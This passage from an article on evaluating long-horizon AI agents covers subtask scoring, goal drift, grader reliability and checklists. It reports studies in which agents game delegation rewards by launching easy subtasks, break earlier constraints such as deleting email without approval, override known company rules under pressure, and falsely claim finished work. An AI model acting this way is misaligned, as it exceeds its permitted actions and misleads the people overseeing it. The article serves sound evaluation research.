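- If the agent delegated, the delegated parts must be concrete, must not overlap, and must help with searching, checking or combining information.

An agent that does all the work itself can still pass. An agent fails, even if the answer is right, if it passes nearly its whole task to a copy or wastes launches trying to delegate beyond the permitted depth. These rules allow many good divisions, but the judge has to decide whether the subtask's answer is correct without a known answer to compare it with.

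The formula uses the average success of the children because when Gandhi and colleagues instead rewarded the number of successful children, the agent learned to launch many easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate eventually collapsed. The average removes the incentive to create more subtasks, but an agent could still raise it by delegating only easy ones, so high subtask success does not show that the subtasks were worth creating.

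Scoring subtasks separately helped with training. In a crafting game, agents rewarded for their own subtasks completed 89% of test tasks, compared with 79% when every agent received the root agent's reward. The game has exact checks, so this result doesn't show how accurate the language-model judge is.

A judge can also grade a plan before the agent acts on it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs a language model to assess only the written plan, given the tools and information available when the agent wrote it. Relying on a tool that doesn't exist would count as a flaw. The judge must not mention the agent's actions or the final answer, so a lucky result cannot raise a bad plan's score. But a plan that looks sensible can still fail for reasons the judge cannot see. For example, neither the agent nor the judge would know that the sales file contains duplicate rows without looking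 at it.

### Supplying the subgoals

If poor planning causes an agent's failures, giving it a good plan should help. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate phone apps. Its benchmark sets the same 100 kinds of task, such as adding an alarm or a contact, in 52 apps. Eleven agents working from instructions alone succeeded 38.7% of the time on apps from an established benchmark and 27.3% on new apps with the same functions.

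To test whether planning explained the gap, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short list of subgoals for each task. They gave it only the instruction, so the list was the same for every app and did not include the location of any button. Five agents then attempted the tasks with and without the subgoals.

| Kinds of app | Without subgoals | With subgoals | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
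| Messages, files, maps, contacts, clock | 37.8% | 40.9% | +3.2 |
| To-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendar | 18.3% | 14.8% | −3.5 |

Over all 5,165 pairs of runs, this is a net loss of about 0.6 points. In the first group, where subgoals helped, the gap between familiar and new apps grew from 14.9 to 18.8 points, though the increase could be due to chance. One agent, UI-Venus-7B, accounted for much of the gain in that group, with a rise of 9.6 points.

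This is good evidence that these agents did not mainly lack a general list of subgoals, but poor planning may still have caused failures. Tran and colleagues point out that when an agent fails both with and without the subgoals, the cause is unclear because the list may be wrong or incomplete. An agent may also need a plan for the particular app, such as which menu to open first, and Gemini could not provide one. All five agents were models the researchers could run themselves, so stronger agents might respond differently.

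Plans seem to help more when they include knowledge of the environment. Qiao and colleagues trained a small model to write plans, partly on household tasks, and gave its plans to other agents. GPT-4's success rate on two sets of household tasks rose from 27.1% to 40.7% and from 28.4% to 47.0%. On a shopping task, its score rose by less than one point. The hints that sharply raised success in *AutomationBench* also named the exact app functions to call. In both cases the agent received information about its environment along with the division of the task, so the gains cannot be credited to the division alone.

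### Matching a plan or measuring its effect

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well divisions of a task matched annotated ones and how those divisions affected final scores. They compared a single agent with several systems that divide work among sub-agents, including the 2024 planning system TDAG. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, TDAG scored 5.2 points lower than the single agent on command-line tasks and 6.4 points higher on everyday tasks. All three existing systems they tested did worse than a single agent on both coding benchmarks.

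Their explanation is that a task divides well where a single link in its dependency graph joins two otherwise separate parts. Coding tasks had fewer such links than research and everyday tasks. To test this, they annotated the links in the everyday tasks and checked whether each system divided the work there. Task score per token was more strongly related to avoiding wrong divisions than to finding every good one. Unnecessary sub-agents use tokens, so part of that relationship may come from dividing the score by tokens.

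With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, TDAG and the researchers' own system, SAIGE, matched the annotated links about equally well on a measure that combines wrong and missed divisions, but their final scores differed. On the everyday tasks, SAIGE scored 71.8 and TDAG scored 59.9. Part of the difference probably comes from how the sub-agents share information. SAIGE lets sub-agents fetch earlier results when they need them, and its score fell to 66.2 when Yuan and colleagues turned this feature off.

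The effect on final success is the better measure for deciding whether an agent should divide its work, because any division that works counts. But it also depends on how well the sub-agents carry out their parts. On one course-enrolment task in MS-Eval, GLM-5.3 ran its sub-agents in parallel and finished in 23 steps, compared with 36 when it worked alone. GPT-5.6 Sol ran four sub-agents one after another and took 63 steps, compared with 25 alone. Both models completed the task, so measuring success alone would not show this difference. Comparing their plans with the reference helps explain it.

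A fairer test of a plan would have the same agent attempt each task several times in each of three ways, with its own division, with the reference division, and with no division. Repeated attempts are needed because an agent can solve many more tasks on a second attempt without delegating anything, as MiniMax-M3 did.

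## Do completion scores show whether an agent still pursues its original goal?

A completion score shows which checks passed, usually at the end of a run. It can't show by itself whether the agent was still pursuing its original goal, because different failures can produce the same score and most benchmarks never make an agent choose between that goal and another one. Researchers who study goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its original goal, build tests in which two goals call for different actions.

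### Three failures with the same score

Suppose three agents attempt the sales report, and all of them calculate the totals from a file that still contains duplicate rows. Each passes five of the seven leaves and scores 0.71, but for different reasons:

- **The first agent cannot do the work.** It tries to remove the duplicates, but its code doesn't recognize them.
- **The second loses track of the goal.** It knows how to remove duplicates and planned to do so, but after a long search for the right file it goes straight to the totals.
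- **The third pursues a subgoal at the goal's expense.** It removes the duplicates, finds that its script for the totals no longer runs, and puts them back so that it can finish the totals.

Agents that stop early or spoil finished work lose points too, even if their goal hasn't changed. Skipping a subtask can be a sign that an agent is still pursuing its goal, as when two of ArbiGraph's models mostly ignored a branch that the final answer did not need.

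An agent can score high despite the second or third failure. Suppose the company also told the agent at the start never to change the original sales file. A fourth agent removes the duplicates from the original instead of a copy but does everything else correctly. It passes all seven leaves and scores 1, because no leaf covers that instruction. Such constraints apply to every step of the run, so a designer who lists what an agent must finish can easily leave them out.

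### Finished tasks that break an earlier instruction

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents finish a task while breaking a constraint from earlier in the conversation. In its main example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but get approval before deleting any email. After many unrelated, harmless exchanges, the user asks the agent to resume the job.

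They ran 103 scenarios in four versions, with a short or long conversation in between, and with the constraint either repeated in the latest request or left in the history. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

| Conversation | Constraint | Finished safely | Finished unsafely | Finished in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Repeated | 89.3% | 1.0% | 90.3% |
| Short | Only in the history | 90.3% | 1.0% | 91.3% |
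| Long | Repeated | 88.7% | 1.0% | 89.7% |
| Long | Only in the history | 76.3% | 12.4% | 88.7% |

Between the last two rows, the share of finished tasks falls by one percentage point, while the share finished unsafely rises from 1.0% to 12.4%. A benchmark that counted only finished tasks would miss nearly all of this change.

The four versions also help identify the cause. GPT-5.5 kept to the constraint after a short conversation without a reminder, and after a long one when the user repeated the constraint, so it was able to do the work safely. After a long conversation, Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, finished 25.0% of tasks unsafely without a reminder and 17.5% with one, so losing sight of the constraint explains only part of its failures.

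Long runs also give an agent more chances to break a constraint. Shen and colleagues show that if the chance of a violation is at least *ε* at every opportunity, given that the agent has behaved safely so far, then over *n* opportunities

chance of at least one violation ≥ 1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If the chance of a violation at each opportunity, *ε*, is 1%, an agent with 100 independent opportunities has a 63% chance of committing at least one. An average over actions would still show about 99% compliance, even if the one violation deleted someone's email.

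Agents may also stop following prohibitions sooner than they stop following instructions to do something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model that refused a prohibited action at turn 1 of a conversation but performed it by turn 11, while still doing everything it was required to do at turn 25. The tests used stand-ins for real security rules, so the timing may differ in practice. But if the pattern holds, an agent that has stopped obeying prohibitions will still get full marks on a benchmark that checks only required actions.

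An agent may break a rule without having forgotten it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent can finish only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that lacks one of its two required signatures. An agent that keeps the rule falls slightly short of the goal, so it would get a lower completion score than an agent that breaks the rule.

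Across 12 open models, agents broke rules found in company documents in 32.2% of runs. The rate rose to 43.6% when the harness pressured them with an instruction to finish the task and sent them back to work whenever they stopped. When the user stated the same rules in the request, the rates were 4.7% without this pressure and 8.5% with it. Under pressure, 98.3% of document-rule violations came after the agent had opened the document containing the rule. In 87 of 98 such runs that a language model reviewed, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

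The agents most often overrode a rule to achieve the user's goal. In those cases, they pursued the goal too single-mindedly rather than drifting from it. A count of broken constraints therefore can't measure goal drift, although it is still worth reporting.

### The 2025 goal-drift experiments

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests language models that manage a simulated investment fund. An agent receives a goal at the start, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. At each step, which represents three months, it gets new stock prices and buys or sells. Some stocks fit the original goal and others fit a competing goal, such as maximizing profit, so money invested for one goal isn't available for the other.

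The experiment has four conditions:

- **Baseline:** The agent has its instructions, no existing investments and no pressure to change course.
- **Pressure:** For 30 steps, news articles and emails make the case for the competing goal, but never order the agent to adopt it.
- **Goal switching:** The agent first pursues the competing goal as a means to the original one. For example, it maximizes profit until the fund manages a certain sum, and must then notice that it has reached the sum and return to cutting emissions for ten steps.
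- **Both:** The agent switches goals and then faces pressure to keep pursuing the first one.

Goal switching is the condition closest to a nested task, because building up the fund is a subtask of cutting emissions. The researchers tested whether an agent would keep treating the subtask as its goal after finishing it. They fixed the step at which the fund would reach the required sum, and made sure that the agent then had over 95% of its money in profitable stocks. A benchmark that checked only whether the fund had reached that sum would give the agent full marks whatever it did next.

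### How Arike and colleagues measure drift

The first of their two measures covers what the agent buys. Let *φ* be the money it invests in stocks that fit the original goal, divided by all the money it has available to invest. Then

drift through action = *φ*(baseline) − *φ*(test), or 0 if this is negative

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift is 0.2. The second measure covers what the agent fails to sell after switching goals. Let *ψ* be the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that fit the competing goal. Then

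drift through inaction = *ψ*(test) − *ψ*(baseline), or 0 if this is negative

Subtracting the baseline is the best feature of this design. An agent that is bad at finding low-emission stocks will do badly in both runs, so the subtraction removes most of that effect.

The researchers apply the cut-off at zero to each pair of runs before averaging, so small drift scores could come from ordinary variation between runs. If half the test runs score ten points above the baseline and half score ten points below, the average difference is zero, but the reported drift is 0.05.

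### What the experiments found

All four models drifted under pressure when the instructions simply stated the goal. Drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the original goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the instructions called the original goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other one.

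Those stronger instructions did not solve the problem of goal switching. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. By contrast, in 240 runs with goal switching, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, and drifted only a little through inaction in the hardest conditions.

Agents consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right stocks after switching back, but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones as the profit phase grew longer. Judged only by its new purchases, it would have seemed to have returned to its goal.

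To test whether distance from the original instructions was enough to cause drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Nearly every model drifted much less. They then filled the phase with examples of the agent replying in meaningless text, and drift increased with the number of examples. They conclude that agents imitate the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but they call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

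The second test also calls for caution because its drift score doesn't distinguish an agent that has adopted another goal from one that has stopped working. An agent that copies meaningless replies never calls its tools, so it invests nothing and gets the maximum score without having adopted another goal.

The models are long out of date, and Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare newer ones because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it. The design is still useful, and researchers have since made the test harder.

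### Inherited drift in newer models

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also replaced the cumulative measure with one calculated at every step:

drift at step *t* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

A score of 0 means all the money serves the original goal, and 1 means all of it is in the wrong stocks. Since the score depends only on current holdings, an agent that corrects its course can return to 0. Under the earlier measure of drift through action, a bad purchase stays in the total. The new measure still mixes drift with failure to act, because an agent that invested nothing would score 0.5, the same as one that split its money equally between the two goals.

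Under pressure alone, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and continued it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Models that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the original goal. In the longest test that combined goal switching with a takeover, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently reached zero drift within ten steps.

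The takeover result matters for any system where one agent continues another's work, including systems that divide a task among sub-agents. However, the takeover under pressure used one GPT-4o mini run, so another might have given different results.

In the goal-switching takeovers, most models correctly identified the goal they should now pursue and invested new money accordingly, but they did not sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly told the agent to use the whole budget and the same models had recovered fully in other tests. That classification seems fair, but the behavior also shows that an agent can state its goal correctly while acting against it.

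Unclear instructions also explain some of the drift. GPT-5 mini struggled after a takeover until the researchers specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held, and then it recovered consistently. Without this comparison, its earlier scores would have looked like evidence that it had lost the goal.

Another test changed the agent's goal from profit to low emissions by editing the original instructions partway through the run, without telling the agent. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering switched to low emissions. The first two may not have noticed the change, or may have given more weight to what they had been doing. Either way, an agent that sticks to its first goal isn't always doing what its operator wants.

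Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. The drift score was the share of all possible patient pairs in the wrong order. Most of the newer models followed the rule, and after a takeover under pressure only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The sorting is simpler in this task, which may explain the better results. "Drift" is also an odd name for this failure, since an agent that puts a dying patient first may be objecting to its instructions.

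### When the requirements keep growing

The fund experiments create a conflict on purpose, but an agent can also lose earlier requirements in ordinary software work as new ones arrive. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with FeatureLoop, which has 61 tasks based on 34 existing software projects, each task with two to eight stages. In one task, a user of a drawing program first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, then asks for the connectors to follow when a shape moves. At every stage, the earlier features still have to work.

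The requirements form a dependency graph, and the stages follow an order it allows. Feng and colleagues report two scores for the finished software. The first, credit per requirement, is a flat average over groups of related requirements. The second, a strict pass, requires every group to pass and everything that worked before the task to still work. An agent that delivers every new feature but breaks the original software therefore gets full credit but no strict pass, much like the agent that changed the company's sales file.

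Twelve models attempted the tasks under three conditions. They passed 40.3% of tasks when they received all the requirements at the start, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported faults. The table shows selected results for the third condition.

| Model | Strict pass | Credit per requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.5% | 79.3% |
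| Kimi K3 | 70.5% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70.5% | 86.5% |
| Hy3 | 36.1% | 50.1% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest of the 12 models when credit was given per requirement, but GPT-6 Astra passed one more task. Neither score shows whether a missing feature never worked or worked and then broke. To find out, Feng and colleagues kept rechecking requirements that had already passed. Of 642 such cases, 73 (11.4%) failed a later check. In one run, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage of a chat program but introduced an error in the second. It kept adding features through the last four stages without fixing the error, and finished with one of six requirements met.

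Agents also had trouble fully repairing a failed stage. After the user reported a fault, the agent got the whole stage working within two revisions only 15.4% of the time. Of 91 successful repairs to single requirements, 19 still left another requirement unmet.

These are good measurements of lost work, but they are weak evidence that agents forgot the earlier requirements. An edit can break an old feature by accident even if the agent remembers it. Agents also had a higher pass rate with staged requirements, even though the early requests were then further back in the conversation. This gives some reason to doubt that forgetting was the main problem, but staging also gave the agents more turns, which could explain the higher pass rate.

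### Interrupting a task and resuming it

Interrupting an agent tests more directly whether it can hold on to a goal. In *MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026), agents direct one to three simulated robots through jobs such as sorting, cleaning and deliveries. The robots' vision and movement are handled separately, so the benchmark mostly tests the agent's decisions. In some versions, the user tells the agent to stop a job, do something else and continue the first job later.

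The benchmark splits the interrupted job *X* into the part due before the interruption and the part due afterwards, so the required order is

*X*₁ → *Y* → *X*₂

The partial score is again a flat average, so an agent that does *X*₁ and *Y* and then forgets about *X* gets the same 2/3 as one that returns to *X* but can't finish it.

Two additional measurements help to separate these cases. Bernat and colleagues pair each interrupted run with a version that has no online changes. They then calculate how many of the tasks an agent completed in the undisturbed version it also completed in the other:

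robustness = tasks completed in both versions / tasks completed in the undisturbed version

The share of successes an agent keeps under interruptions is measured against its own ability, but this can make a weak agent look better than it is. A small Qwen3 model with special training kept a larger share of its successes than GPT-6.1 Sol, while completing fewer tasks overall. The tasks it could complete may have been mostly easy ones.

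They also directly checked whether agents finished the resumed work in jobs with several robots. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 12 of 21 cases, and the trained Qwen3 model in none of 12. The Qwen3 model had already wrongly reassigned or stopped robots in 22 of 27 decisions at the interruption. GPT-6.1 Sol made no such mistakes.

GPT-6.1 Sol may have remembered the suspended job in some of the other nine cases but failed to finish it. It completed 74.3% of undisturbed tasks with several robots, so it would probably have failed some of the resumed work anyway. With only 21 cases, its true completion rate on suspended jobs could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to over three quarters. Recording whether the agent attempted *X*₂ at all would be more informative than recording only whether it finished.

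Bernat and colleagues provide clearer evidence that the tasks depend on memory. The older model gpt-oss-20b completed 5.7% of undisturbed tasks with the full history, 3.0% with only the last 32 messages, and 1.0% with only the last eight. Its success rate rose when it was given an accurate list of finished and remaining goals, but when a second copy of the model kept the list, the rate fell below that of the model working alone.

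### Achieving a result and preserving a condition

Some subgoals require an agent to change something, and others require it to keep something as it is. Yu (2026), in *LOLPlay*, separates them in 36 tasks from the video game League of Legends, which continues to run while the agent thinks. The tasks have 82 subgoals. Three models attempted every task at three levels of reasoning effort, which gave these totals:

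| Type of subgoal | Example | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve a result | Reach level 5 | 144 of 567 (25.4%) |
| Avoid something | Die no more than once | 53 of 117 (45.3%) |
| Preserve a state | Have at least half the character's mana (magical energy) left at the end | 46 of 54 (85.2%) |

The last two types made up 23% of the subgoals but 41% of those that agents passed. They are easier to pass partly because an agent can meet many of them by doing nothing. One task requires the character Malphite to reach level 5 with at most one death. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at low effort, used all 100 of its responses and ended at level 1 near its own base. It hadn't died, so it scored 50%. GPT-6 Astra, at low effort, met neither condition and scored 0%.

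Across the benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at high effort completed no tasks, yet it passed 9 of the 13 subgoals that involved avoiding something. GPT-6 Astra, at the same effort, passed only 5 of these subgoals but completed six tasks. A score that combines avoidance subgoals with those that require the agent to achieve something can therefore reward an agent that makes no progress.

Leaving preserved conditions out of the score would be worse, because an agent could then reach level 5 by any means. The gate-then-average rule from *Mind2Web 2* is one way to keep them. If the death limit were marked as critical, the idle Malphite run would score 0, because staying within the limit would earn no credit on its own.

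Another option, which Yu does not test, is to subtract what an idle agent would earn:

adjusted score = (score − idle score) / (1 − idle score)

The Malphite run would again score 0, because an idle agent also gets 50%. This adjustment would not work for a task that an idle agent passes completely, but such a task is a poor measure of an agent's ability anyway.

The timing of the check matters too. If a task requires only that a character be alive at the end, the character may die and return along the way. But the final state isn't enough to check a rule such as getting approval before each deletion, so Lee and colleagues search both the action log and the final records, and count a violation if they find one in either.

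### Measurements that could identify a lost goal

In principle, a tester could distinguish the three agents that left duplicates in the sales file by changing one thing at a time. The table shows whether each agent should pass the check for duplicates after each change. The entries are inferences from how the failures differ, not experimental results.

| Change to the test | Cannot do the work | Lost track of the goal | Put the totals first |
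|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only for a clean file, in a short run | fails | passes | passes |
| Repeat the requirement just before the totals | fails | passes | probably fails |
| Supply a script that accepts the clean file | fails | fails | passes |

The most widely used of these comparisons is with a short run. Arike and colleagues subtract the result of a run without pressure, and Shen and colleagues compare short and long conversations directly. Shen and colleagues' combination of length and repetition is especially useful because it shows whether an agent can still follow the constraint when reminded of it late in a run.

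A tester can also ask the agent what it is supposed to be doing. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) does this with models that develop ideas over several turns, and reports how often a model breaks a constraint despite restating the constraints with at least 80% accuracy at the end. This helps distinguish breaking a known rule from forgetting it, but imperfectly, because the question may prompt the model to look back at the rule. A note written before the violation, like those in *Unfinished-Bench*, is stronger evidence that the model had not forgotten the rule.

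Checks during the run would show when the agent began to depart from its goal. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift builds up from actions that each look reasonable, so a check at the end may find it only after the agent has wasted a lot of work. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) proposes testing whether an operator's limits survive after the harness compresses the conversation, and whether they still constrain the agent when it later has a chance to break them.

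Testing only at those moments would probably miss some failures. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes simulated vending-machine businesses in which every model had some runs that got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context was. It would make sense to also test the same small decision at regular intervals, such as whether the agent works on the original sales file or a copy. A steady error rate would suggest that the agent lacks the ability to follow the constraint, while a rising one would suggest that it is losing track of the constraint or that the work is getting harder.

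These checks reveal little unless the original goal and the subgoal sometimes require different actions. An agent that is only pursuing finished totals behaves just like one that is pursuing a correct report until the duplicates make the two goals conflict. The goal-switching experiments create this kind of conflict deliberately, and designers of ordinary benchmarks could add one late in a task. The instructions would need to make the right choice clear, because otherwise the test would measure how the agent interprets an ambiguous request.

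*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's ability from separate subtasks, then tests whether the model uses that ability on the whole task. It counts a shortfall as a lack of goal-directedness. The paper states that this method assumes the model can see how the subtasks fit together and that short subtasks demand less goal-directedness than the whole task. ArbiGraph's results suggest that the same subtask can also be harder inside a longer run, so a tester who measured ability only in short runs could mistake a struggling agent for one that had stopped trying.

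## How reliable are the checklists and the graders?

Every score described so far depends on a grader correctly marking each leaf as passed or failed. The grader is either a program that inspects the final state or a language-model judge that reads the agent's work. Both make mistakes, and the checklist or test environment can also be faulty.

### Programs and language-model judges

A program's main advantage as a grader is that it gives the same verdict every time. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. Rerunning 25,952 programmed checks on the saved attempts reproduced every verdict.

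A repeatable check can still be wrong, either by rejecting a valid solution or by accepting a bad one. One Bank-World task asks the agent to credit a customer for two returns and collect the processing fees. The agent can credit the amounts with the fees already deducted, or credit the full amounts and charge the fees separately. A check for one exact set of transactions would reject the other approach, so the grader compares the net change in the account. This also catches agents that collect the fees twice, which happened in 27 of 32 attempts.

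In another task, the agent divides $40,000 among three business partners. In fifteen attempts, it paid out exactly $40,000 but gave one partner $165 too much. A check on the total would have passed all fifteen, so the grader checks each payment.

Some requirements are hard to check with a program. Rupawalla constructed an attempt in which the agent falsely claimed that the title to a truck had been signed over and shipped. The attempt passed every programmed check, and only the criterion scored by a language-model judge caught the false claim.

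A language-model judge can assess such claims and recognize unexpected solutions, but its verdicts can vary when it grades the same work again, and it may accept work that only looks right. It also often receives only part of the evidence. In Bank-World's multi-turn tasks, where the agent talks to a simulated manager, the grader shortened the tool records to fit a size limit in 780 of 800 attempts. Rupawalla could not establish whether the missing material would have changed any verdicts.

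### How small errors affect strict success

Suppose a grader wrongly fails a correct leaf with probability *a*, and its errors are independent. For a flawless run with *n* equally weighted leaves,

expected average = 1 − *a*

chance of strict success = (1 − *a*)ⁿ

| Correct leaves wrongly failed | Average score | Strict success, 7 leaves | 20 leaves | 50 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 93% | 82% | 61% |
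| 2% | 0.98 | 87% | 67% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 70% | 36% | 8% |

If a grader misjudges 2% of leaves, a perfect run of 20 leaves loses only 0.02 of its score on average, but it has a one-in-three chance of counting as a failure when every leaf must pass.

Lenient errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose an agent completes two of 100 tasks and misses one of 20 leaves in each of the other 98. A grader that wrongly passes 5% of missed leaves, but makes no other errors, would report about seven successes, five of them false. The average score would rise only from 0.951 to 0.953.

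A judge's errors are often not independent. If one misunderstanding causes it to fail ten leaves in the same run, that spoils only one strict result, whereas ten errors spread across runs could spoil several. Averaging over many leaves partly cancels random errors, but it doesn't correct consistent leniency.

### PaperBench's judge compared with human graders

PaperBench needs an automatic judge because grading one attempt by hand can take tens of hours. To test the judge, Starace and colleagues assembled partial replications of five papers, four from the benchmark and one from its development set. Some were written from scratch and others adapted the original authors' code. People graded every leaf, and the researchers treated those grades as correct.

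The judge, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Its accuracy was also 83%, so it disagreed with the human grade on about one leaf in six. Using the larger o1 model raised F1 only to 0.84 and cost $830 per paper instead of $66.

The judge's reliability depended on the type of leaf. The table compares this reliability with the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the best agent in the main test) and of the best human attempts on three papers.

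| Leaf type | Judge's F1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | 0.72 | 35.4% | 72.4% |
| Execution | 0.82 | 1.8% | 20.4% |
| Result Match | 0.94 | 0.7% | 8.9% |

The judge was least accurate on the leaves that gave the agent nearly all its credit. This is especially concerning for the lighter Code-Dev version of the benchmark, which has only leaves of this kind. The judge doesn't seem to pass bad code indiscriminately, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 5.0% on Code Development. However, weak submissions may be easier to reject than plausible code with a subtle mistake.

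A judge with 83% accuracy is useful for estimating an average score, but far too inaccurate for measuring strict success, which requires every leaf of the rubric to pass. The smallest PaperBench rubric has 69 leaves. If the judge wrongly failed 17% of correct leaves independently, a perfect replication would pass all 69 only about three times in a million.

Starace and colleagues did not test the judge on submissions designed to fool it, and they recommend doing so. Comparing verdicts on a fixed rubric also can't show whether the rubric contains the right requirements or weights. The judge's verdicts can change between runs, which adds some noise.

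### The human check of Mind2Web 2

The judge agents in *Mind2Web 2* are grading scripts written for each task. They use a language model to extract claims from the answer and check them, where needed, against the cited web pages. To test them, the researchers drew 15 tasks at random and took two answers to each from different agent systems, leaving out answers that had failed completely. One person, who had not helped develop the judge agents, graded 720 leaves by hand.

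The person and the judge agents disagreed on 35 leaves. An experienced developer of judge agents then reviewed these cases with the evaluator:

| Cause of disagreement | Leaves |
|---|---|
| The human evaluator made a mistake | 27 |
| The judge was too strict or too lenient | 3 |
| The judge couldn't see text in a collapsed part of a web page | 4 |
| Two cited sources gave different years | 1 |

The researchers count the second and third rows as judge errors, so the judge made seven errors in 720 leaves and was correct on 99.03%. The human evaluator made almost four times as many errors. Human grades are therefore an imperfect standard, and some of the PaperBench judge's apparent errors may have been mistakes by the human graders.

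The 99% figure is probably somewhat too high. Before the review, the two sets of grades agreed on 95.1% of leaves. The review covered only disagreements, so it would have missed any leaf that both the judge and the evaluator got wrong. The reviewer also came from the team that built the judges. Even so, the result is much stronger than PaperBench's, partly because the judge agents check narrow claims against specific pages and people refined each script by hand.

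The evaluator also reviewed the 15 rubrics before seeing any answers and agreed with all of them, but suggested stricter partial scoring in two. This check is useful, though it relies on one person's opinion.

A 1% error rate still matters for strict success. The average task has 34 leaves, so if errors were independent and each one failed a correct leaf, about 28% of perfect answers would fail. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors passed incorrect leaves and the four involving hidden text shared a cause.

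### When changing the judge changes the leader

Two judges can agree on nearly every leaf and still rank the models differently. In Bank-World, four models each attempted every task eight times. The benchmark's grader combines programmed checks with a judge's verdicts and gives no credit if a mandatory requirement fails. GPT-6.1 Sol was the main judge, and Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the same attempts.

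The two judges agreed on 97.0% of the criteria they assessed in single-turn tasks and 96.4% in multi-turn tasks. In the multi-turn tasks, the mean rewards were:

| Model tested | Judged by GPT-6.1 Sol (95% interval) | Judged by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 (0.391 to 0.682) | 0.566 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 (0.387 to 0.631) | 0.571 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 (0.265 to 0.614) | 0.465 |
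| Grok 4.7 | 0.426 (0.340 to 0.508) | 0.422 |

On the multi-turn tasks, Claude leads by 0.028 with the first judge, and Gemini leads by 0.005 with the second. Both gaps are tiny compared with the intervals, which reflect how much the results vary from task to task. Rupawalla found all the differences between models on these tasks inconclusive, so neither judge's scores are good evidence that any model leads. Claude had the highest rate of full success under both judges, but that lead was also inconclusive. On the single-turn tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol led under both judges.

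The judges disagreed about full success in only about 11 of the 800 multi-turn attempts. That is too few to explain the overall rise in mean reward under the second judge, so partial credit must have changed too. One changed verdict on a mandatory requirement can change partial credit, because it restores or removes all the credit for the rest of the attempt.

Both judges were also among the models tested, so they may have favoured their own work. The figures show no clear sign of this. Claude raised Gemini's mean more than its own, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave itself a lower mean than Claude gave it. The comparison could still miss a bias that the two judges share.

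A single judge can also be inconsistent. When Claude graded 64 attempts twice from identical evidence, 98.0% of its verdicts stayed the same, but two attempts counted as full successes in only one of the two rounds. Rupawalla points out that consistency doesn't prove accuracy, since two judges can agree on a wrong verdict.

### Tying each item to the task text

The Grounded Checklist method tries to prevent two problems: items that the task never asked for and verdicts with no evidence behind them. Qin and colleagues applied it to 87 tasks that already had an official pass-or-fail test. It works in four steps:

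1. People write general rules for a good checklist item. They do this once for all tasks.
2. A language model reads a task's instruction and official test and writes a checklist, without seeing any agent's run. Every item must include an exact quotation from the instruction.
3. A program confirms that each quotation appears in the instruction and that any test the item refers to exists.
4. A second model reads the log of a run and answers yes, no or abstain for each item. Only displayed files and tool results count as evidence. The agent's own claims do not.

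The score leaves out items on which the judge abstains:

score = items marked yes / (items marked yes + items marked no)

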